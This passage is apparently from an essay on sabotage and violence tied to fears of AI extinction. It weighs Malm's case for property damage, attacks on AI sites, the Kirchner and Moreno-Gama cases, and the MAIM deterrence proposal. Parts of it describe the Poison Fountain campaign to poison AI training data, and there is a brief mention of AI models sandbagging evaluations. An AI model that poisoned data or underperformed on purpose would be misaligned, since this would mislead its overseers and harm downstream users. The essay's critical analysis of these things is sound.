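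The best-known recent defence of property damage is *How to Blow Up a Pipeline* (2021) by Andreas Malm, a Swedish scholar of human ecology. Despite its title, the book contains no instructions. Malm argues that peaceful climate protest has failed, since companies kept investing in fossil fuels through decades of marches. He then argues that movements now famous for non-violence had members who destroyed property, such as the British suffragettes, who broke windows and set fire to buildings. He accepts that destroying property is violence, but thinks it is much less serious than violence against people, because a car can't suffer. Martin Luther King drew a similar distinction after the American riots of 1967, calling them violent but noting that most of the violence was against property.

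Malm also argues against treating equipment that burns fossil fuels as harmless property, because its emissions kill people. If a government won't shut such equipment down, he thinks activists are justified in damaging it, starting with the luxuries of the rich, as long as they don't hurt anyone.

He was partly answering the writer John Lanchester, who had asked in 2007 why people who foresaw a climate catastrophe had not turned to terrorism. Critics now ask AI safety advocates much the same question.

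Critics of Malm usually raise concerns about bystanders, escalation and trust. Saboteurs rarely control who gets hurt. Lubrano's *War Against Technology* (2026) describes a 2022 attack near Grenoble that was meant for two electronics companies but cut off power to thousands of people and hundreds of businesses. Malm could answer that the target was badly chosen and that he would forbid such attacks. That is fair, but a movement of anonymous saboteurs has nobody to enforce his limits.

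Escalation is harder to predict. If a damaged building reopens in a month, the people who damaged it have to decide whether to give up or do something worse. But many people who destroy property never go on to hurt anyone, and Lubrano notes that left-wing and anarchist attacks in Europe mostly damage property and seldom cause casualties.

The loss of trust would especially harm the AI safety community. Companies would share less with its members, as they might after a leak, and governments would be warier of its advice. Companies that feared attacks would have a good excuse to hide their data centres, which would make it harder to enforce the treaty many campaigners want.

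Malm's argument is also weaker for AI than for climate change. Disabling a machine that burns oil cuts emissions at once, and each tonne avoided does a little good. Damaging one AI company may only let another overtake it, and if the damaged company was the more careful of the two, the saboteur has made things worse. Emissions are also already doing measurable harm, while extinction from AI is a forecast. Someone who thinks the forecast is nearly certain will find this difference less important, but their justification then depends on an estimate that few others share.

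### Anti-technology extremism

Most of the people who have recently attacked AI infrastructure don't appear to come from the AI safety community. Lubrano (2026), in *A Silent Escalation*, places them in a tradition he calls anti-technology extremism. Its followers see technology as a single system, a "mega-machine" in which people are only cogs, and ultimately want to eradicate it. He traces these views mainly to insurrectionary anarchists, eco-extremists and eco-fascists. AI has become a favourite target partly because it stands for the whole system.

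Anarchist groups claimed responsibility for all the attacks in the table, which draws on Lubrano's account in *War Against Technology*.

| Attack | Target | Reasons the attackers gave |
|---|---|---|
| Meudon, France, November 2025 | Building site of an AI campus | Mass surveillance and the war in Gaza |
| Berlin, January 2026 | Power supply | Fossil fuels and the electricity that AI data centres use |
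| Pisa, Italy, April 2026 | Building site of a university technology centre | Links between research, technology and war |
| Near Bourges, France, April 2026 | Power supply to arms factories | Links between research, technology and war |

None of these reasons is about losing control of a superintelligence. The Berlin attack left 45,000 homes and 2,000 businesses without power in January. The network behind it, the Vulkangruppe, has carried out at least 13 attacks since 2011, so it was active long before most people had heard of AI risk.

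Lubrano's terms can nevertheless make AI safety advocates sound like anti-technology extremists. He writes that anti-technology extremism draws on beliefs that technology threatens humanity's "existential security", people's livelihoods and their sense of what it is to be human. He also describes a sense of apocalyptic urgency, which many AI safety researchers share. But these researchers want to stop one technology, or delay it until it is safe, whereas an extremist who wants to end industrial civilisation would not be satisfied by a treaty on superintelligence. Many of the researchers also hope that a safe version of the technology will cure diseases.

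He draws this distinction carefully, naming existential risk from AI among the concerns of legal, non-violent groups and warning that treating those groups as extremists could help the real extremists recruit. His category is less useful for a lone attacker whose only fear about technology is extinction. He includes the man accused of attacking Sam Altman's home in April 2026, but acknowledges that such people may have no ties to any particular ideology.

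There is also no comprehensive database of anti-technology attacks. Lubrano says they are often recorded under other headings, such as environmentalism, so nobody can say with confidence what share of attackers fear extinction.

### The attack on Mila

At about 11.45 p.m. on 15 September 2026, Montreal police on patrol found smashed windows and graffiti at an office of Mila, the Quebec artificial intelligence institute. They believed about ten people were responsible, according to Global News' *10 people suspected of vandalism at AI institute in Montreal*. *Protestors Ransack AI Lab* (Wilkins, 2026) adds that another AI company's building nearby was also vandalised and that one slogan was "burn the data centers". Police arrested a 25-year-old woman near the scene and later released her without conditions. "Ransack" is probably too strong, since the police described damage to the windows and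 walls but no destruction of equipment or research.

Wilkins introduces the story with the public's anxiety about an AI doomsday, but there is little evidence that this was the motive. The slogan names a target without giving a reason for attacking it, and fear of extinction is a less likely explanation because the target was Mila. Its founder, Yoshua Bengio, is among the best-known scientists warning that AI could cause human extinction, and he was due to speak in Montreal that week. Someone who regards all AI research as part of the race might still have chosen Mila, just as a Stop AI protester once confronted a speaker at an effective altruism conference.

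The timing suggests a wider hostility to the industry. The Canadian Press' *Offices of Montreal-based artificial intelligence institute vandalized, one arrested* (2026) reports that the attack came hours before the opening of All In, a large AI conference that Mila had helped to organise. Activists had called a demonstration against the conference for the next day. In their appeal, which PASC (2026) published, they criticise surveillance at work, military AI, capitalist power and the land, water and energy that data centres use, but don't mention extinction. They invite readers to put up graffiti and to "act directly on the technologies of control and misery".

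No public evidence connects the people who wrote that appeal to the vandals, and Montreal had seen similar damage before. BetaKit's *Has the AI “techlash” reached Canada?* reports that in the summer somebody sprayed "action anti tech" on an automated self-service bakery, which vandals had already attacked once in recent months. It seems unlikely that the bakery was attacked to prevent human extinction.

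To explain why people choose such targets, Lubrano cites research suggesting that when AI harms someone, it is often unclear which person is responsible, so people direct their anger at whoever and whatever they can see. A well-known institute with its name on the building is a visible target, and so is a shop with no staff. This explanation remains a guess in the Montreal case until the police identify the attackers.

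### Poison Fountain

The case closest to the AI safety community is Poison Fountain, a project launched in January 2026 that calls on people to corrupt the data AI companies collect from the internet to train their models. Futurism quotes the project's statement, which cites Geoffrey Hinton and presents machine intelligence as a threat to the human species. Judged by their aims, the project's organisers would belong to the field.

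Their identity is less certain. The technology news site The Register first reported the project, and its anonymous source claimed that the members work for major American AI companies. Only one person made this claim, and the members have not given their names. An outsider would also have a reason to make it, because a warning from insiders attracts more attention. The source is therefore weak evidence that AI company staff are behind the project, though it is good evidence that the project exists.

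The anonymity of Poison Fountain's members also prevents anyone from applying the test of recognition, because colleagues cannot vouch for them or break with them.

A defender might deny that this is sabotage, arguing that people may publish what they like on their own websites and that an AI company that takes it without asking has no right to complain about its quality. Some artists use a similar defence. In 2024 researchers at the University of Chicago released Nightshade, a tool that makes images harmful to models trained on them without permission. Its creators said they wanted to get companies to pay artists by making unlicensed training more expensive, rather than to break the models.

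This defence works better for the artists, who are protecting their own pictures and would stop if the companies paid. Poison Fountain aims to damage AI systems, which makes it sabotage no matter who owns the website. Similarly, a farmer who poisons his own apples because he knows thieves will take them is exercising his rights over his orchard, but he is also endangering anyone who buys the apples from the thieves.

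That last danger is the main objection to data poisoning. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* warns of collateral damage, since hospitals and banks might rely on the corrupted systems. AI companies that noticed the corruption could discard the data and would lose only time and money. But if the poisoning succeeded because they missed it, it could harm patients and customers before it harmed anyone at those companies.

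Poisoning training data also fits badly with the AI safety community's fear of systems that their makers can't control. A corrupted model might be less capable, but it might also be just as capable and less predictable. Large companies can afford to check their data, but a university group that studies safety may not be able to, so the poisoning could harm safety researchers instead of the companies.

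### The employee who works badly on purpose

If Poison Fountain's members really do work for AI companies, they could do more damage at work than online. Workplace sabotage is an old idea. In a 1916 pamphlet, the American labour organiser Elizabeth Gurley Flynn described sabotage as workers' conscious withdrawal of their industrial efficiency. She was writing about workers who wanted better pay and conditions, and an employer could end their slowdown by meeting their demands.

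Suppose Leila, an engineer at an AI company, comes to believe that the model she is helping to train will lead to a superintelligence that nobody can control. She tells her managers, who listen but disagree. She stays in her job but spends two days on work that needs one, and she doesn't correct mistakes she notices. Nobody knows she is doing this deliberately.

Leila owes her employer honest work in return for her salary. This duty would be weaker if the company were doing something seriously wrong. But she could end it by resigning, and instead she is taking money for work she is secretly trying to undo.

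Even if the company deserved to be deceived, her colleagues would not. They plan around her results and may take the blame for her mistakes. Some of them probably share her fears and use the same code to test whether the model is safe, so a fault she ignores could hide a danger from them.

Members of the public have claims on both sides of the conflict. Those who might die in a catastrophe have a strong claim that Leila should not help cause it, and those who will use the model next year have a claim that she should not knowingly leave faults in it.

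Her best argument is that resigning would achieve less. The company would replace her, perhaps with someone who had no doubts, whereas by staying and working slowly she keeps a faster worker out of the job. But the delay she causes is small. If she is one of 500 equally productive engineers and works at half speed, the project loses 0.1 per cent of its labour. If progress depends only on labour, this delays a one-year project by about nine hours. She could cause a longer delay by leaving a serious fault in place, but the fault's other effects would be much harder for her to predict.

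Michael Davis's idea of complicity also counts against her, because she still contributes half a day's work every day. She would stop contributing if she left or openly refused to work on the model. If she openly refused, her managers could move her to another project, and her colleagues would know not to depend on her. Refusing unpaid overtime would also be fine, since it deceives nobody.

People in the field have a particular reason to dislike what Leila does. Safety researchers call it "sandbagging" when an AI model deliberately performs below its ability, and they treat it as a serious problem because it makes tests of the model unreliable. An engineer who deliberately underperforms also makes everyone's results unreliable, and a company that caught her would probably trust its other worried employees less.

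During the Second World War, some people in occupied Europe deliberately worked slowly in factories that supplied the German army, and few people now blame them. They owed the occupiers no loyalty and often couldn't resign safely. Leila can resign, but she might still have good reason for a brief deception. If her manager told her to remove a model's last safeguard tonight, and she pretended the task would take until morning so that she could reach a regulator, she would be gaining time for somebody else to decide, whereas if she secretly did bad work for months, she would be making the decision herself.

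### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Some prominent people in the field have proposed sabotage by governments, on a much larger scale. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then the head of the data company Scale AI. The paper describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which any state that aggressively tries to dominate AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project.

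Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a state racing to build a superintelligence may succeed and gain power over every other state, or may lose control of the system and endanger them all. Its rivals have a strong motive to prevent both outcomes. They could begin with covert interference and, if that failed, go as far as attacking data centres. This threat should deter every state from trying to race ahead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the leading powers are already in this position. To make it more stable, they want states to explain in advance how they would respond, build large data centres away from cities and allow some inspection.

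The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the principle that nuclear powers don't attack each other because the victim would retaliate. But nuclear retaliation comes after the attack, whereas under MAIM a rival has to stop the project before it is finished, so the rival must find out about it in time.

A simple calculation shows how demanding this is. Let G be what a state expects to gain if its project succeeds, L what it loses if rivals sabotage the project, and q the probability that they do so in time. The state has reason to race if (1 − q)G is greater than qL, which means that rivals can deter it only if

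q ≥ G / (G + L).

If the prize is worth nine times the loss, the threat of sabotage deters a state only when the chance of success is at least 90 per cent. The expected prize shrinks if the state's leaders believe they might lose control of the system themselves, and once it equals the loss, a 50 per cent chance is enough. MAIM therefore works best among governments that already share some of the AI safety community's fears.

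David Abecassis of MIRI objected in 2025 that the trigger comes too late. He proposed drawing the line earlier, because progress could be very fast and hard for outsiders to see if AI systems began to develop their own successors. But an earlier line makes false alarms more likely, since ordinary research looks more like a forbidden project. A false alarm could be very serious because the states most likely to sabotage each other's data centres also have nuclear weapons.

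### Does the field object to sabotage, or to who commits it?

The field may object to sabotage only when private actors carry it out. The most striking evidence comes from the Center for AI Safety, whose director published a proposal, MAIM, in March 2025 in which states threaten to destroy each other's AI projects. Later that year, the Center parted with John Sherman over his remark about burning down AI labs. Andrew Critch made a similar distinction when discussing pivotal acts. He objected to AI companies preparing to destroy hardware, but not to humanity as a whole doing so. Abecassis criticised MAIM mainly as unlikely to work as described.

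This distinction can be defended on principle. Only a few states could sabotage a foreign data centre, but thousands of people could damage a local one, so the unilateralist's curse is much stronger among private individuals. Many people also think states have a right to use force that individuals lack.

On the other reading, the field objects to sabotage itself, and MAIM is an exception that its supporters hope nobody ever has to use. A threat can prevent a race without being carried out, and part of the paper's argument is a prediction about what states will do anyway. The reasons against private sabotage also apply when a government is responsible. Bystanders still lose their electricity, and retaliation by a nuclear power would be far worse than anything that followed the attack on Mila. PauseAI and several other groups want a treaty with open rules, under which a government that shut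 down a data centre would do so publicly and by agreement.

The first reading fits the published positions on damage to equipment better, though a few authors can't speak for a field with no membership. It explains Leila's case less well. Her conduct seems wrong mostly because she deceives people who rely on her, and a government agent who took her job in order to slow the project would deceive the same people. Anyone who accepts covert sabotage by states has to explain why the agent may deceive them and Leila may not.

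## Violent acts, disavowal and the question of membership

Malm and most other defenders of sabotage draw the line at hurting people, and so does every AI campaign group with a stated rule. Two men who feared extinction from AI have allegedly crossed that line. Sam Kirchner co-founded Stop AI, and Daniel Moreno-Gama had posted on the public forums of two campaign groups. Much of what follows is alleged by former colleagues and callers to the police in Kirchner's case, and by prosecutors in Moreno-Gama's.

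### Sam Kirchner's disappearance

Kirchner had trained as an engineer and delivered food for a living. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher and one of the movement's harshest critics, collected his earlier remarks in the Techdirt article *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*. In October 2024 he told the podcast host John Sherman that he was willing to die for the cause. He also wanted a prosecutor to charge OpenAI's executives with the attempted murder of eight billion people.

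Remmelt Ellen, an adviser to Stop AI, later wrote that Kirchner had often panicked in the months before November 2025 and feared that AI would kill his sister within one to three years. A commenter quoted Ellen's posts beneath Jacobine's article on the Effective Altruism Forum. Ellen said that other organisers had spoken sternly to Kirchner and that the group had agreed he should give up his early position of influence.

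Stop AI's statement gives the fullest account of the following days. The group says that in the week of 17 November, Kirchner assaulted a member who refused to give him access to its funds. Goldman identifies the member as Matthew Hall, one of the group's leaders. Kirchner also renounced non-violence, and Hall feared he might get a weapon and use it against staff at AI companies. Omni's *Motståndet mot AI växer*, a Swedish summary of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that Kirchner told a friend at their last meeting that it was too late for non-violence.

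Stop AI kept him from getting the money, told the police it was worried and expelled him. Members met him later on the day of the alleged assault, and he accepted responsibility and agreed to acknowledge his actions publicly. They were still in contact with him on the evening of Thursday 20 November and did not think he posed an immediate threat.

The next morning Kirchner was due at a press conference outside the San Francisco courthouse, and he had a court hearing that day. He missed the hearing, and a judge issued a warrant for his arrest. Members of Stop AI found his home in West Oakland unlocked, and Ellen wrote that he had left his laptop and phone behind. The members warned security staff at the major AI companies. Shortly before 11 a.m. somebody called the police about a man threatening to harm people near OpenAI's offices. OpenAI told its San Francisco employees to stay inside, circulated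 pictures of the man and advised people to take off their badges before leaving the building.

Accounts of what he threatened differ. The San Francisco Standard reported that callers told police he had threatened to go to several OpenAI offices and "murder people", and that police warned he could be armed. Stop AI said it knew of no specific threat and had not believed he had a weapon. A senior member of OpenAI's security team told staff that day there was no sign of an active threat. Nobody disputes that he missed his hearing and disappeared, or that OpenAI locked down its offices. But no court has tested the allegation of assault, and no attack by him on an AI company is known. In July 2026 his whereabouts were still unknown.

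### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Moreno-Gama was 20 and lived in Spring, a suburb of Houston, Texas. His lawyer says he worked at a pizzeria and attended community college. In *Criminal Complaint*, FBI agent Villalobos (2026) swore to the following account of Moreno-Gama's actions in San Francisco on 10 April 2026.

Before 4 a.m. he threw an incendiary device at Altman's property, setting fire to the top of a driveway gate. Nobody was hurt. About 90 minutes later he struck the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and told security staff that he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there. The evidence includes surveillance video from both places.

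He was also carrying a three-part document, which Villalobos believes he wrote. In the part titled "Your Last Warning", the author states that he killed or attempted to kill Altman, and lists the names and apparent addresses of AI executives and investors. He adds that he has to lead by example if he is going to urge others to kill. Another part deals with "our impending extinction", and the last is a letter to Altman in case Altman survived. Moreno-Gama seems to have emailed a version to people at his former college the same day. If he wrote it, the document is strong evidence that fear of extinction was his motive.

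State prosecutors charged him with two counts of attempted murder, attempted arson and several other felonies, listed in full in the SF District Attorney's *Texas Man Charged With Two Counts of Attempted Murder* (2026). They allege that he had also brought a gun, a knife and ammunition from Texas. The federal charges are attempted destruction of property by means of explosives, which carries five to 20 years in prison, and possession of an unregistered firearm, which carries up to ten. The relevant statute counts an incendiary device as a firearm. In the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), the US attorney, Craig Missakian, said he would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that Moreno-Gama meant to change public policy or coerce officials. Newspapers that omit this condition make the accusation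 sound more settled than it is.

Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May, according to SFist's *20-Year-Old Texas Man Accused of Firebombing Sam Altman's House* (2026). His public defender, Diamond Ward, said he had acted in a mental health crisis and without any desire to harm. She complained that prosecutors were "turning a vandalism case into an attempted murder", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*. His parents said he had never harmed anyone and that they had been trying to get him treatment.

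ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that at the 8 July hearing the judge scheduled a preliminary hearing, which decides only whether the evidence is strong enough for a trial, for 19 August. Ward said her client was experiencing acute psychosis at the time of the attack. He has a diagnosis that could make him eligible for diversion, under which a defendant receives treatment instead of ordinary prosecution, but the defence was not seeking it at that stage.

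It is also uncertain whether he acted alone. Maxwell (2026), in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, reports that police were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel two days before the attack to request a late checkout for him. This is weak evidence of a conspiracy, since a friend who knew nothing of his plans could have made the call.

Two shootings belong in a separate category. Someone fired shots at Altman's house after the April attack, when Moreno-Gama was already in jail, and no known motive links the gunfire to fear of AI. Omni also mentions an unknown attacker who fired 13 shots at a politician's house in Indianapolis that month and left a note reading "no data centers". People oppose data centres for many reasons, and nothing in the note suggests that the attacker was worried about extinction.

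### What the groups knew about Moreno-Gama

Moreno-Gama joined PauseAI's public Discord server about two years before the attack. In its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), PauseAI says he posted 34 messages there in that time. It says none explicitly called for violence, though moderators thought one was ambiguous and warned him. He attended no events, took part in no campaigns and had no role in the group.

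Goldman quotes a message that Moreno-Gama posted on 3 December 2025: "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." The message looks sinister now, but at the time it could easily have come from someone who wanted more people to write to Congress. A moderator who banned everyone who wrote like this would have banned many of the server's members.

His contact with Stop AI, several months before the attack, was briefer and more worrying. The group says that he joined its public forum, introduced himself and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Somebody answered with a firm yes, and he never posted there again.

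Stop AI tells this story in its own defence, and the answer did follow its rules. Still, one wishes that somebody had asked him why he wanted to know. Forbidding all discussion of violence keeps a forum respectable and protects the other people on it, but it also means that a person who is considering violence leaves without hearing any argument against it. On the other hand, people ask about forum rules for innocent reasons, and a volunteer moderator has no training in judging strangers. A private message offering to talk would have taken little effort, though we can't know whether it would have helped.

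### How the groups disavowed the two men

A disavowal is a group's public statement that a person or act does not belong to it. The main disavowals in these cases differ in how much connection the groups admitted.

| Group and person | When | Connection the group acknowledged | What the group did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop AI on Kirchner | 22 November 2025, the day after he disappeared | He was "one of our members" | Expelled him and warned the police and AI companies |
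| PauseAI US on Kirchner | Within days | A joint protest in February 2024, before Stop AI existed | Restated its rules and its separation from Stop AI |
| PauseAI on Moreno-Gama | Within three days of the attack | 34 messages on its public server | Banned him after the attack |
| Stop AI on Moreno-Gama | 14 April 2026, four days after the attack | An introduction and a question on its forum | Described the answer it had given him |

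The Future of Life Institute, which had no connection to either man, also spoke up. Its head, Anthony Aguirre, condemned violence and intimidation on the day of the attack on Altman's home (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026, *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman*).

Stop AI's statement on Kirchner was the most criticised of these. It was also the most damaging to the group that made it, because the group accused a co-founder by name and described its own internal fight. The group closed by telling Kirchner that it cared about him and that, as far as it knew, he had not "yet crossed a line you can't come back from", and ended with the words "We will NEVER pause. We WILL win."

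On the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter called Jason thought those last words were really inappropriate on a day when hundreds of people were afraid that Kirchner might hurt them. He also objected to the suggestion that Kirchner could return, and wrote that Kirchner's time working on AI in any capacity had to be over. Another commenter assumed Stop AI meant only that Kirchner had not yet seriously harmed anyone.

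The part about the line is easier to defend than the slogan. Someone who is thinking about violence and believes his life is already ruined has one less reason to stop, so it made sense to tell Kirchner that he still had something to lose. Sherman also publicly begged him not to do anything violent. Jason's demand is compatible with this, since Kirchner could have had a future outside AI campaigning. The slogan was aimed at supporters and did nothing to help Kirchner or OpenAI's staff. It presented his breakdown as part of a fight the group intended to win.

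Critics have also complained about missing evidence. After Kirchner vanished, Sherman deleted his interview with him from YouTube and podcast platforms, and a documentary Sherman had made with Stop AI is no longer available there either. Weiss-Blatt kept copies of both. Sherman may only have wanted to stop spreading words he now regretted, but the deletion made it harder for outsiders to learn what Kirchner had been saying in public a year earlier.

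PauseAI nearly made the same mistake. One of its moderators started removing Moreno-Gama's messages, as was usual after a ban, until others realised that investigators might need them. PauseAI disclosed this itself. It has good reason to keep such records because its defence depends on what the messages contained.

### Illness or ideology

Ellen had urged Stop AI's organisers to change their statement before they published it, but they declined. He described Kirchner's behaviour as a mental health crisis and asked people to treat Kirchner with care so that he would not kill himself. Some readers saw this explanation as a way to avoid asking what the group had taught its members. Tobias Häberli, who quoted Ellen's thread on the forum, accepted that Kirchner might have had a breakdown but hoped that Stop AI would consider its own role in it.

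Ellen did bring ideas into his account, suggesting that Kirchner's panic came partly from Yudkowsky's prediction that an AI might suddenly improve itself and take over the world. He asked people to stop saying that AGI may kill everyone by 2027. Yarrow Bouchard, another commenter, noticed that Ellen then used apocalyptic language himself. Ellen had written that companies were driving a mass extinction and that Altman and Elon Musk were would-be dictators who wanted to make people expendable.

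In Moreno-Gama's case, almost everyone who offers an explanation has an interest in it, though that doesn't make them wrong. His defence lawyer needs a jury to doubt that he intended to kill, and prosecutors need to prove that he did. Campaigners would prefer to blame illness, because that puts some distance between the attack and their message, while their critics would prefer to blame ideology.

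Both explanations can be true. An illness may affect whether somebody acts on a fear, while the ideas around him affect whom he blames. A psychotic man in another decade might have attacked a politician or a neighbour. Even Ward says her client had publicly argued for peaceful measures against the danger of AI, so on her account his fear was more than a symptom. Most people with a mental illness never attack anyone, and neither do most people who fear AI, so neither is enough to explain what Moreno-Gama allegedly did.

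### Whether disavowal defines violent members away

Some commentators called Moreno-Gama a PauseAI activist or an active member. PauseAI and Stop AI both replied that he had never been a member. Critics suspect that the groups could have given this answer whatever had happened. If a group forbids violence and disowns anyone who commits it, the claim "our members are non-violent" can never turn out to be false.

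Philosophers call this move the "no true Scotsman" fallacy, after an example by Antony Flew. A man claims that no Scotsman would do a certain shameful thing, learns of one who has done it, and replies that no *true* Scotsman would. He has protected his claim by changing what "Scotsman" means.

One way to detect the fallacy is to ask whether the group would define membership the same way if the news were good. Suppose that Sofia, a student, joins PauseAI's server, posts 34 messages in two years, attends nothing and then wins a national science prize. PauseAI can disown Moreno-Gama if it would also regard Sofia as a stranger who had once used its server, but not if it would boast that one of its activists had won. Its denial passes this test fairly well, because the facts it cites, such as his absence from events and campaigns, don't depend on the attack, and others can check some of them.

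Holly Elmore, the head of PauseAI US, gave a little weaker denial. She told Goldman that Moreno-Gama "didn't get any further in onboarding or having any official role". Her wording implies that joining the server was a first step into the movement, even if few people take the next one. She also pointed out that the server belonged to the global organisation and that her group organises elsewhere, which is accurate but would mean little to an outsider reading about two groups called PauseAI. Moreno-Gama was a sympathiser on the edge of the movement, so "active member" overstates his role, but the groups' denials leave out how someone first becomes involved.

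Kirchner, by contrast, was a co-founder of Stop AI when he allegedly assaulted Hall, and expelling him afterwards doesn't change that. Stop AI itself called him one of its members in November 2025. In April 2026, however, it wrote that it "has always adhered to nonviolent activism". That may be a fair description of its organised protests, but it doesn't fit Kirchner's alleged assault or the earlier words of his co-founder Guido Reichstadter, who wrote in September 2024 that if people treated AI developers in proportion to the danger they were creating, "many would have a bullet put through their head".

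The same group firmly warned a stranger who had only asked about discussing violence. Yet Reichstadter has spoken at its events since leaving it. A group that took its own rule literally would at least want him to withdraw that sentence publicly before he spoke.

Elmore has a stronger claim to have broken with Kirchner for reasons that predate the violence. "I kicked them out", she said of Stop AI's founders. She excluded Kirchner in 2024 over blockades, well before anybody accused him of assault, so she can't have done it to escape embarrassment over that accusation, though PauseAI US could not have known then how his campaigning would end.

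None of this settles whether the two men belonged to the AI safety community as a whole. Both shared its aim of preventing extinction but allegedly used means that every group rejects. Nobody in the movement seems to have known Moreno-Gama, but people there knew and worked with Kirchner, so it would be false to claim that violence has only come from outsiders.

### The Zizians

The community had faced this problem before with the Zizians, a small group around a blogger called Ziz LaSota. LaSota moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in the 2010s and took part in events run by the rationalists, a community interested in clear thinking that grew up around LessWrong. LaSota was worried about AI, but the group also developed its own beliefs about animals, the mind and never giving in to threats. It fell out with the organisations it had admired. In 2019 LaSota and three other people, all masked,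 blocked the entrance to a rationalist gathering in California. Some rationalists later published warnings about the group.

Authorities have linked the Zizians to six deaths between 2022 and 2025. The dead were a landlord in California, the parents of a woman associated with the group, a US Border Patrol agent in Vermont, and two members of the group. Prosecutors have charged several other members.

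Weiss-Blatt calls the Zizians a "murder cult" of doomers, the critics' name for people who expect AI to kill everyone. The Zizians did come from the same milieu, so it has produced violence. But none of the known victims built AI, and the deaths seem to have followed from quarrels over rent and family and from a traffic stop. The case is therefore better evidence that an intense, isolated group can become dangerous than that fear of superintelligence makes people attack AI companies.

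### Whether organised groups restrain people

PauseAI argues that without organised, peaceful movements there would be "isolated, desperate individuals acting alone", with nobody to urge restraint. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, told Goldman that the attack made non-violent organising more important, because it gives people something other than violence to do.

Moreno-Gama's case offers little support for this, because he had found both groups and neither stopped him. A defender can correctly reply that people who join a march and never attack anyone don't appear in the news, but the argument then depends on successes that nobody can count.

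Kirchner's case is better evidence, though it concerns a group that PauseAI US disowns. He had plenty of company in the movement and still came to reject non-violence, so membership did not protect him from despair. But the people around him noticed the change. They moved him away from influence, refused him money, told the police and warned the companies, all before anybody outside the group is known to have come to harm. Someone who held the same beliefs in isolation would have had nobody to take these steps.

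It is less clear that the group handled him well. Its members had seen him panic for months, and the police had reason to expect more from a warning by his closest colleagues. Still, they reported a friend and founder to the police within days, which people in tight political groups often find very hard.

### Responsibility for alarming language

Émile Torres, a philosopher who once shared many of the field's beliefs and now criticises them, has argued that people who think humanity's whole future is at stake can come to see almost any means as proportionate. Weiss-Blatt's argument is more psychological. She told Goldman that apocalyptic talk can radicalise young, anxious followers looking for a purpose, even if nobody explicitly calls for violence. In December 2024, almost a year before OpenAI's lockdown, she asked on Twitter whether Stop AI was creating the next Unabomber, the American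 recluse who killed three people with bombs in a campaign against modern technology.

Membership is irrelevant to Weiss-Blatt's charge, because a book or podcast can influence someone who has never met its author. PauseAI's count of Moreno-Gama's messages therefore doesn't answer it. The better question is how much the ideas contributed.

FBI statistics record roughly 250 aggravated assaults a year for every 100,000 Americans, so any movement with 100,000 followers would probably include some violent people whatever it taught them. Two alleged cases among everyone who has heard that AI might cause extinction are too few to show that the message makes people more violent. The message much more plausibly affects whom violent people target. Moreno-Gama allegedly travelled from Texas with a list of AI executives and a text about extinction, which would be an unlikely coincidence. Lubrano told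 Goldman that it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of groups that raise concerns about AI. He thinks that ignoring such concerns can itself feed resentment.

Whether a warning is reckless also depends on whether it is true. Weiss-Blatt regards the fears as imaginary, so she sees only harm in spreading them. Suppose Karim, an engineer, has good evidence that a dam above a town may fail. He should say so, even if a frightened resident might assault the dam's owner. He would bear more responsibility for an assault if he told a crowd that the owner was murdering their children and that they had until Friday to stop him. He could warn them about the dam without saying either of those things.

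Much of Stop AI's language resembled Karim's second speech. The group described OpenAI's work as the "attempted murder of everyone and every living thing on earth", and Reichstadter wrote that people at the company wanted to see the public dead. Saying that a company's staff want to kill you, unlike criticizing its conduct as unacceptably risky, suggests that you are under attack, and most people believe they may fight back when they are. A speaker can foresee that some listeners will draw that inference, whether or not a forecast of extinction could ever justify it.

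Deadlines have a similar effect. A person who thinks that everyone will die by 2027 will see no point in a treaty that might take ten years. Ellen was right to see a danger in such dates. But someone who sincerely expects disaster by 2027 can't honestly say they expect it in 2050. They can at most say how uncertain the date is, how many experts disagree, and perhaps what they want people to do about it. Yudkowsky's critics often cite his remarks about airstrikes on data centres alongside such predictions, although those remarks concerned enforcement by governments.

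PauseAI responds to the claim that campaigners invented the fear of AI by pointing out, reasonably, that many AI developers share it. In 2023 Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who lead OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. If it is irresponsible to tell the public that AI could kill everyone, these leaders are responsible too. Hours after the attack on his home, Altman wrote that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified", while asking people to tone down their rhetoric and tactics.

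This reply covers the warning but not everything campaigners have said, since Altman, Amodei and Hassabis did not accuse anyone of murder when they signed the statement. It also only partly helps the companies, because some activists are so angry precisely because the people building the technology admit the danger and carry on. In the sentence about bullets, Reichstadter accused developers of endangering humanity "cognizantly", meaning in full knowledge, and their own public statements are the easiest evidence for that.

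Altman also suggested that a critical profile in The New Yorker, published that week, might have played a part in the attack. The profile probably doesn't explain why Moreno-Gama came to San Francisco, because, according to Maxwell, he had checked into a hotel there by 6 April, the Monday of that week, and his message about midnight was four months old. The article might still have influenced what he did after he arrived. But investigating a powerful man's honesty is ordinary journalism, and a magazine that had to avoid any story that might provoke an unstable reader could publish very little about anyone.

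## The argument from extinction risk to violence

Nirit Weiss-Blatt worries that talk of extinction may tip unstable people into violence. Other critics argue that anyone who really expects AI to kill everyone ought to support attacks on the people who build it, so campaigners who condemn violence must be insincere or afraid. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, collected examples of this argument in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* after the attack on Sam Altman's home. One critic found it incoherent to say that a man will cause human extinction but that nobody may stop him by force. Another told campaigners to have the courage of their convictions.

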